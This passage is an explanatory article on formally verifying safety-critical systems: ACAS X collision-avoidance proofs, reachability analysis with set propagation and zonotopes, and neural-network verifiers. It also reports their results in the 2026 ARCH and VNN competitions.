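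For the advice "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", the worst case is a pilot who barely complies, accelerating upwards at a quarter of gravity until the climb rate reaches 1,500 and then holding it. Any other pilot who obeys will be higher at every moment. So if the other plane is always more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below a pilot on this lowest path, it stays clear of all the permitted paths. Starting from level flight, the barely compliant pilot gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. The advice is therefore safe against a plane at the same height closing at 800 feet per second, if the range is at least just over 4,900 feet and the pilot reacts at once.

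The researchers proved this condition in KeYmaera X, along with a version for pilots who react late. That version assumes the worst case, in which the pilot accelerates in the wrong direction during the delay. The researchers also wanted a formula that a computer could evaluate quickly for billions of states, so they proved that the condition is equivalent to a longer one without "at every moment".

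The designers of ACAS X saw early results and objected that the condition was too strict. The system tries not to disturb pilots, so it often begins with mild advice and strengthens it later if necessary. The researchers then defined advice as *safeable* if it is safe or if later advice can still make it safe, and proved a condition for safeable advice too.

The comparison covered all 648 billion combinations for which the table stores scores, and took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. A counterexample was a state in which the table's advice failed the condition although some other advice would have met it. The strict condition, applied to the 196 billion states with no earlier advice, gave about 15 billion counterexamples. Many were harmless because the full system resolved them with later advice. The safeable condition gave between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples,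 depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. That is at most 0.14% of the 648 billion combinations.

In one counterexample to the strict condition, a plane climbs at 33 feet per second while another, 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher, descends at 25 feet per second. The horizontal distance between them shrinks by 200 feet per second. If neither pilot changes course, the first plane passes 560 feet above the second. The table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who obeys levels off about 70 feet above the starting altitude, and the planes then pass about 30 feet apart vertically unless the system corrects its advice in time. The ACAS X team had found this behaviour independently through simulation and was fixing it.

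In a safeable counterexample, both planes were descending, 300 feet apart in height and closing slowly. The table's advice to one plane was to keep descending. That plane was already sinking at 2,000 feet per minute, and the system could order a descent of at most 2,500, which was not enough to get away. Even the strongest later order to climb would have come too late, but an order to climb at the outset would have worked.

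These findings are useful evidence about a version of ACAS X under development, but they do not prove that the system is safe. The researchers call the comparison a thorough test. It covers the table's stored points but not the values between them, and it assumes the exact positions of both planes are known. The conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, so some of the counterexamples may pose no danger.

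The proofs also assume that the other plane flies in a straight line at constant speed. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) removes that assumption by treating the encounter as a game. The other pilot may manoeuvre, even unhelpfully, and the proof shows that the first pilot always has a response that avoids the near collision. The proof still assumes a limit on how hard the other plane can turn or accelerate, because no strategy can escape a plane that is strictly more agile.

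### When nobody finds an invariant

A friendly competition compares provers for hybrid systems each year. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for July 2026. KeYmaera X attempted 213 problems in three modes: with a proof script written for the problem, with hints such as a known invariant, and with no help.

| Problems | Number | With script | With hints | Automatic | Automatic in 2025 |
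|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hybrid systems | 61 | 60 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| Nonlinear continuous motion | 141 | 101 | 56 | 85 | 59 |
| Games against an opponent | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Case studies (trains, aircraft, robots) | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Without help, the prover solved two thirds of the problems, up from 54% a year earlier, and all of the gain came from problems about continuous motion. The figures for hints are low because the program no longer falls back on full automation when a user's own instructions fail. Successful automatic proofs took three seconds or less on average. In the case studies, which are closest to real engineering, automation did no better than the year before, and three of the eight still needed a script.

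A second prover, HHLPy, relies on its users to supply the invariants. It verified 103 of the 141 problems about continuous motion, and for most of the rest its developers had not found a suitable invariant. They did find invariants for a water tank whose valve has three settings. No single invariant fitted the whole motion, so they used a separate one for each setting. HHLPy then automatically checked the more than 690 resulting statements and proved that the water level always stays between 190 and 1,100.

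Every safe system has an inductive invariant, because its reachable set meets all three conditions. But it may be impossible to write a formula for that set, and the search for a simpler invariant can fail even when the system is safe. Quesel and colleagues note that for hybrid systems no procedure can confirm every true guarantee, even with unlimited time.

A restricted search for invariants can fail to prove even an easy case. Suppose a car starts 60 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second and brakes at once with b = 5. It stops with 20 metres to spare. A program that searches only for invariants of the form d ≥ c · v, for some constant c, will never prove that the car stops before the wall. If c is more than 3, the condition fails at the start. If c is 3 or less, consider a state where the car is moving at 20 metres per second and d is exactly c · v. From there, d falls at 20 metres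 per second and c · v falls at no more than 15, so the condition immediately stops holding.

This failure does not show whether the car is safe. The engineer can look for a crash in simulation, let the program use a richer family of formulas (one that includes v² would be enough), or change the design until a simple invariant fits. For example, if the car must begin braking at least 80 metres from the wall, d ≥ 4v is enough to prove that it stops in time.

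## Enclosing all futures of a continuous system

When nobody can guess an invariant, a computer can build a suitable set of states by working forward from the start. In a finite model, the computer could do this one state at a time. But a car whose speed is uncertain has infinitely many possible states at every moment, so the computer has to move whole sets of states forward, a method called *set propagation*. The result is an over-approximation of the reachable set, and it is hard to keep it small enough to be useful.

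### A braking car, one second at a time

Suppose a car starts braking at a speed between 19 and 21 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by between 4.5 and 5.5 metres per second every second, and the rate can vary within that range from moment to moment as the grip changes.

After one second, the highest possible speed is 21 − 4.5 = 16.5 and the lowest is 19 − 5.5 = 13.5. The car goes farthest if it starts at 21 and brakes at 4.5 throughout, which takes it 18.75 metres. At the other extreme it covers 16.25 metres. These two ranges enclose every state the car can be in, whatever its starting speed and however the grip varied. The computer takes them as the new starting set and repeats the calculation:

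| Time (s) | Distance covered (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 19 to 21 |
| 1 | 16.25 to 18.75 | 13.5 to 16.5 |
| 2 | 27 to 33 | 8 to 12 |
| 3 | 32.25 to 42.75 | 2.5 to 7.5 |
| 4 | 32.8 to 48 | 0 to 3 |
| 5 | 32.8 to 49 | 0 |

The stopping distance therefore lies between 32.8 and 49 metres. The formula v²/(2b) gives the same bounds, but most systems have no such formula, and the stepwise method doesn't need one.

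Each row of the table describes a single moment, so a proof also needs a set that covers the time between rows. Otherwise it could miss a cyclist who crosses the road 10 metres ahead and is gone before the first second is over. During that second, the distance is between 0 and 18.75 metres and the speed is between 13.5 and 21 metres per second.

### Bounding motion without solving the equations

For most equations, nobody can find the extremes directly, but a program can bound the motion by trying a range and checking it. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and always grows at a rate equal to its own value, and the step lasts a tenth of a second. The program tries the range from 1 to 1.2. Inside it, the rate is at most 1.2, so the quantity grows by at most 0.12 and ends no higher than 1.12. It cannot leave the range during the step, because it would first have to grow by 0.2. The true value at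 the end is about 1.105. The range from 1 to 1.1 fails the check, since growth at a rate of 1.1 could carry the quantity to 1.11. When a range fails, the program tries a wider one or a shorter step.

Linear systems allow a more direct method. In such a system, every rate of change is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a disturbance, which engineers write as x′ = Ax + w. Without disturbances, the matrix e^(Aτ) carries every state to where it will be a time τ later. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, describe the step as

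Sₖ = e^(Aτ) Sₖ₋₁ ⊕ τW ⊕ E.

Here W is the set of possible disturbances, and ⊕ adds every point of one set to every point of the other. E is a small ball that covers the error from approximating the effect of the disturbances as τW. The first set, S₀, must contain every state the system can reach between time 0 and τ. To build it, the program takes the smallest convex set that contains the starting states and their successors one step later, then adds a margin for paths that curve outside it. Each later Sₖ then also covers a whole interval of time.

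The size of E shrinks with the square of the time step τ. Halving τ quarters the error added at each step but doubles the number of steps, so the total error roughly halves.

### Safe, unsafe or undecided

If a wall stands 50 metres from where the car begins to brake, the enclosure doesn't reach it, which proves that the car doesn't hit the wall within the five seconds. The car is at rest by then, so it won't hit the wall later either.

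Suppose a cruder program assumes that the car travels for the whole of each second at its highest speed in that second. It gets a stopping distance of up to 21 + 16.5 + 12 + 7.5 + 3 = 60 metres. If the wall is 55 metres away, this enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, so the program can't determine whether the car is safe. With steps of half a second, the same program gets 54.4 metres, which proves the car safe.

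If the wall is 45 metres away, no refinement will help, because a car that starts at 21 metres per second and brakes at a constant 4.5 metres per second squared hits the wall at 6 metres per second. This one behaviour refutes the guarantee. Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* that set propagation does not produce concrete counterexamples, so engineers look for them separately, for instance by adjusting simulated runs to bring them closer to the unsafe set. Simulations also have numerical errors. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe how CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, rechecks a seemingly unsafe run with sets before it reports a violation in a system with a neural controller.

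Chen and Sankaranarayanan illustrate the undecided case with a model of an automated insulin pump. For one version of the control program, the enclosure showed that the patient's blood glucose stays below 260 milligrams per decilitre for 24 hours. For another version, the analysis could not establish that limit, which may mean that the program is dangerous or only that the enclosure is too loose.

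### The wrapping effect

Enclosures become loose because each step starts from the previous enclosure, including any states in it that the system cannot reach. This looseness can grow quickly, even for a system as simple as a weight oscillating on a spring without friction. In suitable units, the weight's position and velocity form a point that circles the origin at a steady rate. In this example, the possible starting states fill a square 2 units wide, centred on the origin.

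After an eighth of a full swing, the square has turned by 45 degrees and its corners lie on the axes, 1.41 units from the centre. A program that stores only a range for the position and a range for the speed has to enclose it in an upright box 2.83 units wide. The program then turns this box by 45 degrees and encloses it in another upright box, 4 units wide. After eight turns, every true state is back where it began, but the box is 32 units wide, 16 times as wide as the original square. After a second full swing, it is 256 times as wide. This growth is called the *wrapping effect*, and *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* uses the same rotation to show that the excess can grow exponentially.

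Shorter steps widen the box further. If the program boxes the square after every degree, the box ends up about 480 times as wide after one swing, because each of the 360 boxings adds some excess. This problem didn't arise with the braking car because the car that has gone farthest is also the fastest, so the upper ends of both ranges belong to the same behaviour.

### Sets that turn and sets that bend

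A *zonotope* is a set that a program can turn without boxing it. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors called generators:

{ c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ : each αᵢ between −1 and 1 }.

The square has two generators, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The program turns the square by turning its generators, and after eight turns the result is exactly the original square. Zonotopes are also compact. A box in 20 dimensions has more than a million corners, but storing it as a zonotope takes only 420 numbers.

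To add a disturbance, the program appends the disturbance's generators to the list, so the list grows with every step. Many programs shorten it by enclosing the zonotope in a simpler one, which brings back the wrapping effect. Althoff and colleagues describe a way to avoid this for linear systems whose equations don't change over time. The program tracks the starting set and the effects of the disturbances separately. At each step, it transforms the starting set and a single step's disturbance, and adds that disturbance to a running total that it never has to transform. The work then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, with no extra error.

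Zonotopes have straight edges and no dents, so they are a poor fit for the curved sets of states that nonlinear systems can reach. Suppose a robot drives 10 metres in a straight line, but its heading may be off by up to 30 degrees either way. Its possible final positions form an arc. Any zonotope that contains the arc also contains the point halfway between the arc's ends, which is 8.7 metres from the start, although the robot must end exactly 10 metres away.

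A *Taylor model* follows the curve with polynomials and adds an interval for what they miss. If θ is the error in the heading, in radians, the robot's final position is

(10 − 5θ², 10θ − (5/3)θ³),

give or take 4 centimetres in each direction. A *polynomial zonotope* achieves much the same by multiplying its generators by powers and products of the αs.

| Representation | How tight it is | Typical cost of a step with n variables |
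|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Loose whenever the variables depend on each other | About n² operations |
| Zonotopes | Exact under linear maps, loose for curved sets | About n³ |
| Polynomial zonotopes | Can follow curves, exact even under quadratic maps | About n³ for a linear map, n⁴ for a quadratic one |
| Taylor models | Can follow the same curves, but the added interval can grow like any other box | As for polynomial zonotopes |

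Going from 10 variables to 100 multiplies n⁴ by 10,000, so it makes sense to use the simplest sets that still separate the reachable states from the unsafe ones.

### Splitting, switching and rounding

Many programs handle a nonlinear system by replacing its equations with linear ones near the current set and adding a bound on the error. The error grows roughly with the square of the set's width. If an enclosure is too loose, the engineer can split the starting set, analyze each piece and combine the results. The pieces must cover the whole starting set, and every piece must pass. Halving the width along every variable cuts the error to about a quarter, but in a seven-variable system it makes 128 pieces.

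When a system switches between modes, the number of sets the program must follow can also grow. The toy car brakes once the gap to the wall is 50 metres or less. If the enclosure of the gap runs from 45 to 55 metres, part of the set has switched to braking and part has not, so the program must follow both. Further switches can multiply the sets until the program runs out of time. Merging them keeps the number down, but the merged set includes the space between them, and the error may grow rapidly.

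Rounding can make an enclosure too small, which is worse than making it too large because the proof may miss a reachable state. A program can prevent this by rounding the lower end of every range down and the upper end up. For example, a program that works to five digits would store one third as the range from 0.33333 to 0.33334. Ariadne, a library for analyzing nonlinear systems, rounds every operation this way.

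### Simulations with a guaranteed neighbourhood

Simulating many runs takes less computation than tracking sets of states, but it can miss whole regions. Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a small model with four modes from 5,000 random starting points, and one mode appeared in only six of the runs. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

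Lipschitz continuity limits change between neighbouring states, which can turn samples into a guarantee. A similar limit can be used for simulated runs. Suppose the distance between two behaviours under the same disturbances grows by a factor of at most K up to a given time. Then one run also covers every behaviour that starts within a distance r of it, because each ends within Kr of where the run ends. Simulations can therefore prove safety if there are enough runs to cover the whole starting set, with a similar allowance for disturbances.

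The factor K can be large. If two behaviours can separate at a rate of up to their current distance per second, K is about 148 after five seconds. Behaviours that start within a centimetre of a run are then guaranteed only to end within about a metre and a half of it. According to *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025), the computation needed for simulation-based methods grows exponentially with the number of variables, but for many set propagation methods it grows only polynomially.

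### From a few seconds to forever

An enclosure normally covers only a limited time, but a proof for unlimited time is possible if a later set lies inside an earlier one.

Suppose a lane-keeping controller steers a car so that its sideways distance x from the centre of the lane obeys x′ = −x + w, where the wind w can add up to 0.1 metres per second in either direction. The car starts within 1 metre of the centre. It stays within 1 metre during the first second, and by the end of that second it is within about 0.43 metres. Every state it can then be in was already a possible starting state, so the same calculation applies to each later second and shows that the car stays within 1 metre of the centre forever. The argument works only if the equation and the limits on the wind don't change over time.

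In general, once a newly computed set fits inside the earlier ones, all the sets computed so far together form an inductive invariant that nobody had to guess. Some systems never reach this point. The weight on the frictionless spring never settles, so even a small enclosure error keeps the later sets from fitting inside the earlier ones.

When a system settles towards a limit, the sets enclosing its states may shrink so slowly that none fits inside the one before. Users of the tool CORA had this problem with a platoon of three vehicles whose radio link repeatedly fails and recovers. They enlarged the enclosure by 1% after 50 seconds and checked that the system re-entered the enlarged set. CORA took 162 seconds to prove that the vehicles always keep their minimum distance.

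### What the tools managed in 2026

The platoon was one of the problems in the 2026 ARCH friendly competition, in which KeYmaera X also took part. According to *ARCH26* (2026), the organisers run the tools on the same hardware, which makes the times comparable.

Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026) report the results for linear systems. Two tools entered, CORA and JuliaReach. The *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019) lists seven. The largest problem models heat spreading through a block, with one variable for the temperature at each grid point. CORA bounded the temperature at the centre for a grid of 125,000 points in about 20 minutes. JuliaReach handled this size only in a version that checks separate moments and not the time between them.

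Neither tool solved the version with a million points, whose matrix would take up eight terabytes if stored in full. The failure is probably due to the two tools rather than to set propagation itself, since Chen and Sankaranarayanan cite earlier work on linear systems with more than a billion variables.

Developers usually tune their tools to the competition's problems, so the organisers also generated six random systems that no developer had seen, with unsafe sets close to the reachable sets. The results on these six systems are the best indication of what an ordinary user can expect. CORA solved each of them in less than a minute, including one with 5,000 variables. JuliaReach solved none of the three with 500 or more variables.

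The kind of disturbance affects computing time as much as the number of variables does. In one problem with 2,000 variables, the task is to find how fast a point on a beam can move during a hundredth of a second while a load pulls at the beam's end. JuliaReach took under 4 seconds when the load was uncertain but constant, and more than 14 minutes when the load could change at any moment. CORA's time rose only from 37 to 68 seconds.

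In another problem, a spacecraft approaches a target and may have to abort at any moment in the first four hours. CORA took 239 seconds to prove that, after an abort, the spacecraft drifts clear of the target until the end of the fifth hour. JuliaReach did not solve this version.

The nonlinear problems (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) are far smaller. Of the six tools that took part, four propagate sets, KeYmaera X proves theorems, and PRoTECT searches for barrier certificates.

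| Problem | Variables | Horizon | Tools that solved it, with times in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 2 | 3.64 time units | JuliaReach 1.6, CORA 9.6, DynIbex 21, Ariadne 81 |
| Chemical reaction, hardest version | 3 | 40 s | KeYmaera X 0.2, JuliaReach 217, CORA 310, Ariadne 594, DynIbex 6,432 |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 4 | 200 minutes | CORA 37, JuliaReach 61, DynIbex 141 |
| Two linked oscillators | 5 | 7 time units | JuliaReach 0.4, PRoTECT 338, CORA 571, DynIbex 1,028 |
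| Enzyme reactions, widest starting set | 7 | 20 time units | JuliaReach 0.9, PRoTECT 4.4, CORA 248, Ariadne 299, DynIbex 1,820 |
| Car following a planned path | 10 | Length of the plan | JuliaReach 32, CORA 152, DynIbex 573 |
| Power grid after a fault | 15, plus 27 tied to them by equations | 5 s | CORA 299 |

Some of these times are not directly comparable because the tools proved different things. The car's steering and acceleration are subject to disturbances that can change at any moment, but JuliaReach can only treat these disturbances as unknown constants, so its 32-second run gave a weaker guarantee than CORA's 152-second run. PRoTECT's certificate for the oscillators holds only to within a numerical tolerance of one in ten million, but its certificate for the enzymes covers unlimited time.

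The width of the starting set greatly affected running time. When the enzyme problem's starting ranges became ten times as wide, DynIbex's time rose from 12 to 1,820 seconds, even though its users had split the wide set into 64 pieces. Ariadne did not finish the rendezvous problem because the spacecraft could abort at any time within a half-hour window, which created too many branches.

An engineer who finds an invariant that proves the required bound doesn't need an enclosure. For the chemical reaction, the task was to bound the sum of three concentrations. The set-based tools took between 3.6 minutes and 1.8 hours on the hardest version. KeYmaera X proved in a fifth of a second that the sum never changes, because the three rates of change add up to zero.

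Much of the success with nonlinear systems still depends on experts. To get CORA through the oscillator problem, its developers split the starting set into 13 pieces and placed two artificial boundaries across the flow by hand to shrink the enclosure as it passed. They report that the computed set would otherwise have exploded in size, so an engineer who did not know these techniques would have gotten only an inconclusive result.

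## Systems controlled by neural networks

Many robots and cars now choose their actions with a neural network, a long formula whose constants a training program adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. The formula consists of *neurons*, each of which multiplies its inputs by constants, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function, most often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Because a network is a formula, an engineer can prove things about it, but it may have millions of constants, and a reader can't work out what the network will do from any one of them.

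### A spike between the tests

Three neurons are enough to defeat a careful test. Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

10,000 · (ReLU(x − 0.3001) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.3002) + ReLU(x − 0.3003)).

An engineer who tests the inputs 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1 gets an output of zero all 1,001 times. But at x = 0.3002 the output is 1. The formula is zero everywhere except in an interval 0.0002 wide, which lies between two of the tested inputs.

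A verifier checks whether a network's output satisfies a given condition for every input in a region. For a car, it might check whether the network brakes at every gap between 10 and 30 metres and every speed between 15 and 20 metres per second. The result is either a proof or an input for which the condition fails.

### Bounds and splits

The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, outputs the absolute value of x, which lies between 0 and 1. A program that tracks only ranges computes a range of 0 to 1 for each neuron, and therefore 0 to 2 for their sum. The upper bound is too high because the two neurons can't both output 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

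If the requirement is that the output never exceeds 1.5, this calculation can't determine whether it holds. But the program can split the region at zero. For x between −1 and 0, the first neuron is always zero and the second is between 0 and 1, so the sum is between 0 and 1. In the other half, the neurons swap roles and the sum has the same bounds. The two halves cover every input, so the requirement holds.

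A better way of bounding makes the split unnecessary here. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The x cancels when the two lines are added, so ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1. *Linear bound propagation* carries such lines through the network layer by layer, which tracks how the neurons depend on the same inputs. The lines still leave some slack at each neuron, and in a network with many layers the slack builds up and the program has to split.

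*Branch-and-bound* combines the two ideas:

1. Compute bounds on the output for the whole region.
2. If the bounds satisfy the condition, this region is finished.
3. If not, look for an input that violates the condition, and stop if one turns up.
4. Otherwise split the region in two and treat each part in the same way.

The program can split the range of an input, or it can split on a neuron, with one case where the neuron's sum is positive (on) and one where it isn't (off). Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, a ReLU network is a linear formula and the question is easy to answer. However, n neurons have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. In practice, many patterns can't occur, and good bounds let the program settle many others at once.

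No known method avoids this growth for every network, because the problem is *NP-complete*, as Sasaki and colleagues note. This means that a computer can quickly confirm a counterexample, and that every other problem with quickly confirmable solutions can be translated into a question about a network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that translates logical formulas into networks. Each formula is made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", where a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true). A neuron that computes ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one such neuron per clause, and a few more to reject inputs between 0 and 1, the network can produce the forbidden output exactly when some choice of values makes the whole formula true. A verifier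 that was fast on every network could therefore solve all such formulas quickly.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

The standard test problem comes from ACAS Xu, the ACAS X variant that gives turning advice to uncrewed aircraft. Its advice comes from a table too large for an aircraft's computer, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. It takes five inputs that describe the encounter, such as the distance to the other plane, and outputs a score for each of five possible pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

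The benchmark has ten properties. One is that the network doesn't advise "clear of conflict" when the other plane is straight ahead and approaching. Properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 cases to check. In 2017, the first solver for such networks took between seconds and days on these properties, and some runs never finished.

In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. The French tool PyRAT took between 1 and 6 seconds on each of the first 55. Graphics processors account for only some of the progress, since the tool nnenum settled 183 questions on ordinary processors, though it also got one wrong.

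The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47. A failure means the network gives the wrong advice in at least one encounter in the region. It doesn't mean the planes would collide, since the advice a second later may prevent that.

### What the verifiers could settle in 2026

ACAS Xu was one of 24 benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026. Thirteen tools took part. A year earlier, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) listed seven tools and 16 main benchmarks.

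The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that computes linear bounds and searches for counterexamples but never splits, settled 1,551. It settled 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu questions, so about half of them need splitting or an equally strong method.

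| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Questions | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 36 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |

The largest network, VGG16, has almost 2,000 times as many parameters (the constants that training adjusts) as the transformers, yet the winner settled every question about it. In some of those questions only a single pixel could vary, whereas in the transformer questions the whole image could. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also contain several kinds of nonlinear step that are harder to bound than ReLU. A network can also be made harder to verify without changing the function it computes.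 One benchmark does this by rewriting existing networks to have more neurons that can be either on or off.

Of the 209 questions the winner left open, 199 came from six benchmarks about classifying images. Most of these concern *local robustness*, which means that the network still puts a given image in the right class when any or all of its pixels change by a small amount. The proposers of several of these benchmarks had removed the easy questions, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many ordinary questions of this kind a tool could answer.

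Training a network with verification in mind makes its robustness easier to prove but lowers its accuracy. Kaulen trained classifiers to sort small colour photographs into ten classes and let each colour value change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. One network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 66%. With changes of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design classified 57% correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 35%. These proofs cover only small changes to particular photographs. They don't show that the network recognises every photograph of a lorry, and nobody has a formula that defines the set of all such photographs.

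### Wrong proofs and rounded numbers

Verifiers can themselves have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, either because it was false or because the tool supplied no valid counterexample. One unfinished tool had 955 such answers, many caused by a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and the winner had one.

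When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. This works well for checking counterexamples, but a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds an input that refutes it. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks. But the benchmark contains hardly any questions with a counterexample that a search could find, and its proposers warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its 200 reported proofs are weak evidence.

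Two of the benchmarks address this by using problems whose answers are known in advance. One consists of translated logic puzzles. The other contains counterexamples placed where the usual searches miss them, and the winner gave its only wrong answer on that benchmark. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

A subtler problem is that many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while the network runs on a computer that rounds to about seven significant digits. On such a computer, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 when calculated from left to right, because the first step rounds away the 1. It equals 1 if the computer subtracts the two large numbers first. Two machines that add up a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore get slightly different outputs from the same network. A proof about exact numbers may fail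 for the program in the car if it leaves only a very small margin.

Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly inside the permitted region. A tool still got its points if its counterexample's output missed the forbidden range by no more than 0.0001, but the organisers didn't count that counterexample against a tool that had reported a proof. They describe the rule as a compromise. PyRAT includes the rounding errors in its bounds when it runs on ordinary processors.

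### Good answers, bad journeys

Every output of a neural network can satisfy a proven safety condition and the system can still fail. For example, a verifier might prove that a network advising a pilot once a second always outputs "climb" or "descend" when another plane is approaching at the same height. Either instruction would prevent a collision if the pilot kept following it. But if the advice alternates between the two, the plane hardly changes height and the planes collide.

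A network can also be proved to meet a condition that doesn't make the whole system safe. For example, a network may provably brake whenever a wall is within 30 metres, but a car that needs 40 metres to stop can still hit the wall. Verifying the network alone misses this problem because it doesn't take the car's stopping distance into account.

People who test driving networks experimentally have met the same difficulty. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network trained to copy human drivers may match recorded drives closely and still drive badly. A small error takes the car into a situation that is rare in the recordings, where the next error is likely to be larger.

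A verification program can analyse the network and the vehicle together, as a *closed loop*. It starts with the set of possible states, bounds the network's outputs for that set, and then bounds the vehicle's motion until the network acts again, as it would for any other continuous system. The next round starts from the set of states the vehicle could be in at that point. If the network acts ten times a second, analysing five seconds of motion takes 50 rounds.

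If a network brakes a car harder at shorter distances, storing its outputs as a range separate from the distance would include impossible cases in which the car is close but hardly brakes. To avoid this, CROWN-Reach, which is related to α,β-CROWN, bounds the outputs with linear functions of the state and combines these bounds with Taylor models of the motion.

### Cruise control for five seconds

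The neural control category of the 2026 ARCH competition had four tools and twelve benchmarks, the same twelve as the year before. In one of them, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's acceleration. The car starts at position 10 to 11 metres with a speed of 30 to 30.2 metres per second. Another car is ahead at 90 to 110 metres and travels at 32 to 32.2. The car in front suddenly slows down, with a commanded deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. For the next five seconds, the distance between the cars has to be at least

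10 + 1.4 · v metres,

where v is the speed of the car behind. At the start this is about 52 metres.

All four tools proved that the requirement holds. CORA took 3.2 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.9, JuliaReach 0.5 and immrax 0.12. The proofs cover every combination of starting values in those ranges.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the starting gap is large. Under the benchmark's equations, a car that ignored the one in front and held its speed would also pass, with about 15 metres to spare after five seconds. It would break the requirement less than two seconds later. The proof rules out a network that speeds up dangerously, but it doesn't show that this network would brake in time.

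Here are some of the other results, with times in seconds:

| Task of the network | Requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a simple vehicle to a goal | Holds | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | Holds | 33 | 3,466 | Undecided |
| Steer round an obstacle, ordinary training | Holds | 412 | 135 | Undecided |
| Steer round an obstacle, robust training | Holds | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
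| Keep an aeroplane within limits | Violated | 6.8 | 6.1 | 1.9 |

The networks in the two obstacle rows are the same size. Robust training adjusted the network to whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA's proof became 180 times faster.

Whether a network passes verification can depend on how often it is assumed to act. Immrax models networks as acting continuously, and under that assumption one network fails to bring a pendulum into its safe range in time. The other three tools proved that the same network succeeds if it acts every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies.

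### VerticalCAS and the unsolved benchmarks

VerticalCAS is a simplified, open-source version of the part of ACAS X that gives climb and descent advice. It has nine small networks, one for each piece of advice the pilot may have received last. In the benchmark, the pilot's plane starts about 130 feet above another and is sinking towards it. The planes must stay more than 100 feet apart in height for ten seconds, whichever way the pilot follows the advice. The pilot can usually choose from three accelerations each second, so there are up to 59,049 sequences.

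No tool examined all of the pilot's possible choices of acceleration. CORA and CROWN-Reach analyzed a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration and one who always picks the acceleration that brings the planes closest. JuliaReach analyzed only the first pilot. With the first pilot, the requirement holds for initial sink rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and fails for 25.5 and 28.5. With the second, it holds only for 19.5. The full requirement is therefore false for the three faster rates. It remains open for 19.5 feet per second, because an untested mixture of choices might violate it. In the violations found, the planes are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally when the ten seconds end, so these aren't near collisions.

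No tool solved two of the benchmarks in their original form. In the first, a spacecraft approaching another must, for 40 seconds, keep its speed below a limit that increases with the distance between them. Simulations suggest that it does, but CORA's enclosure grew too large to prove it, and JuliaReach succeeded only with half the range of initial velocities. From the least favourable starting point, the spacecraft begins just 0.007 metres per second below the limit.

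In the second, a cart has to balance a pole. The network acts 50 times a second for ten seconds, so the enclosure can grow over 500 rounds. CORA's users obtained a proof when they shrank each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set.

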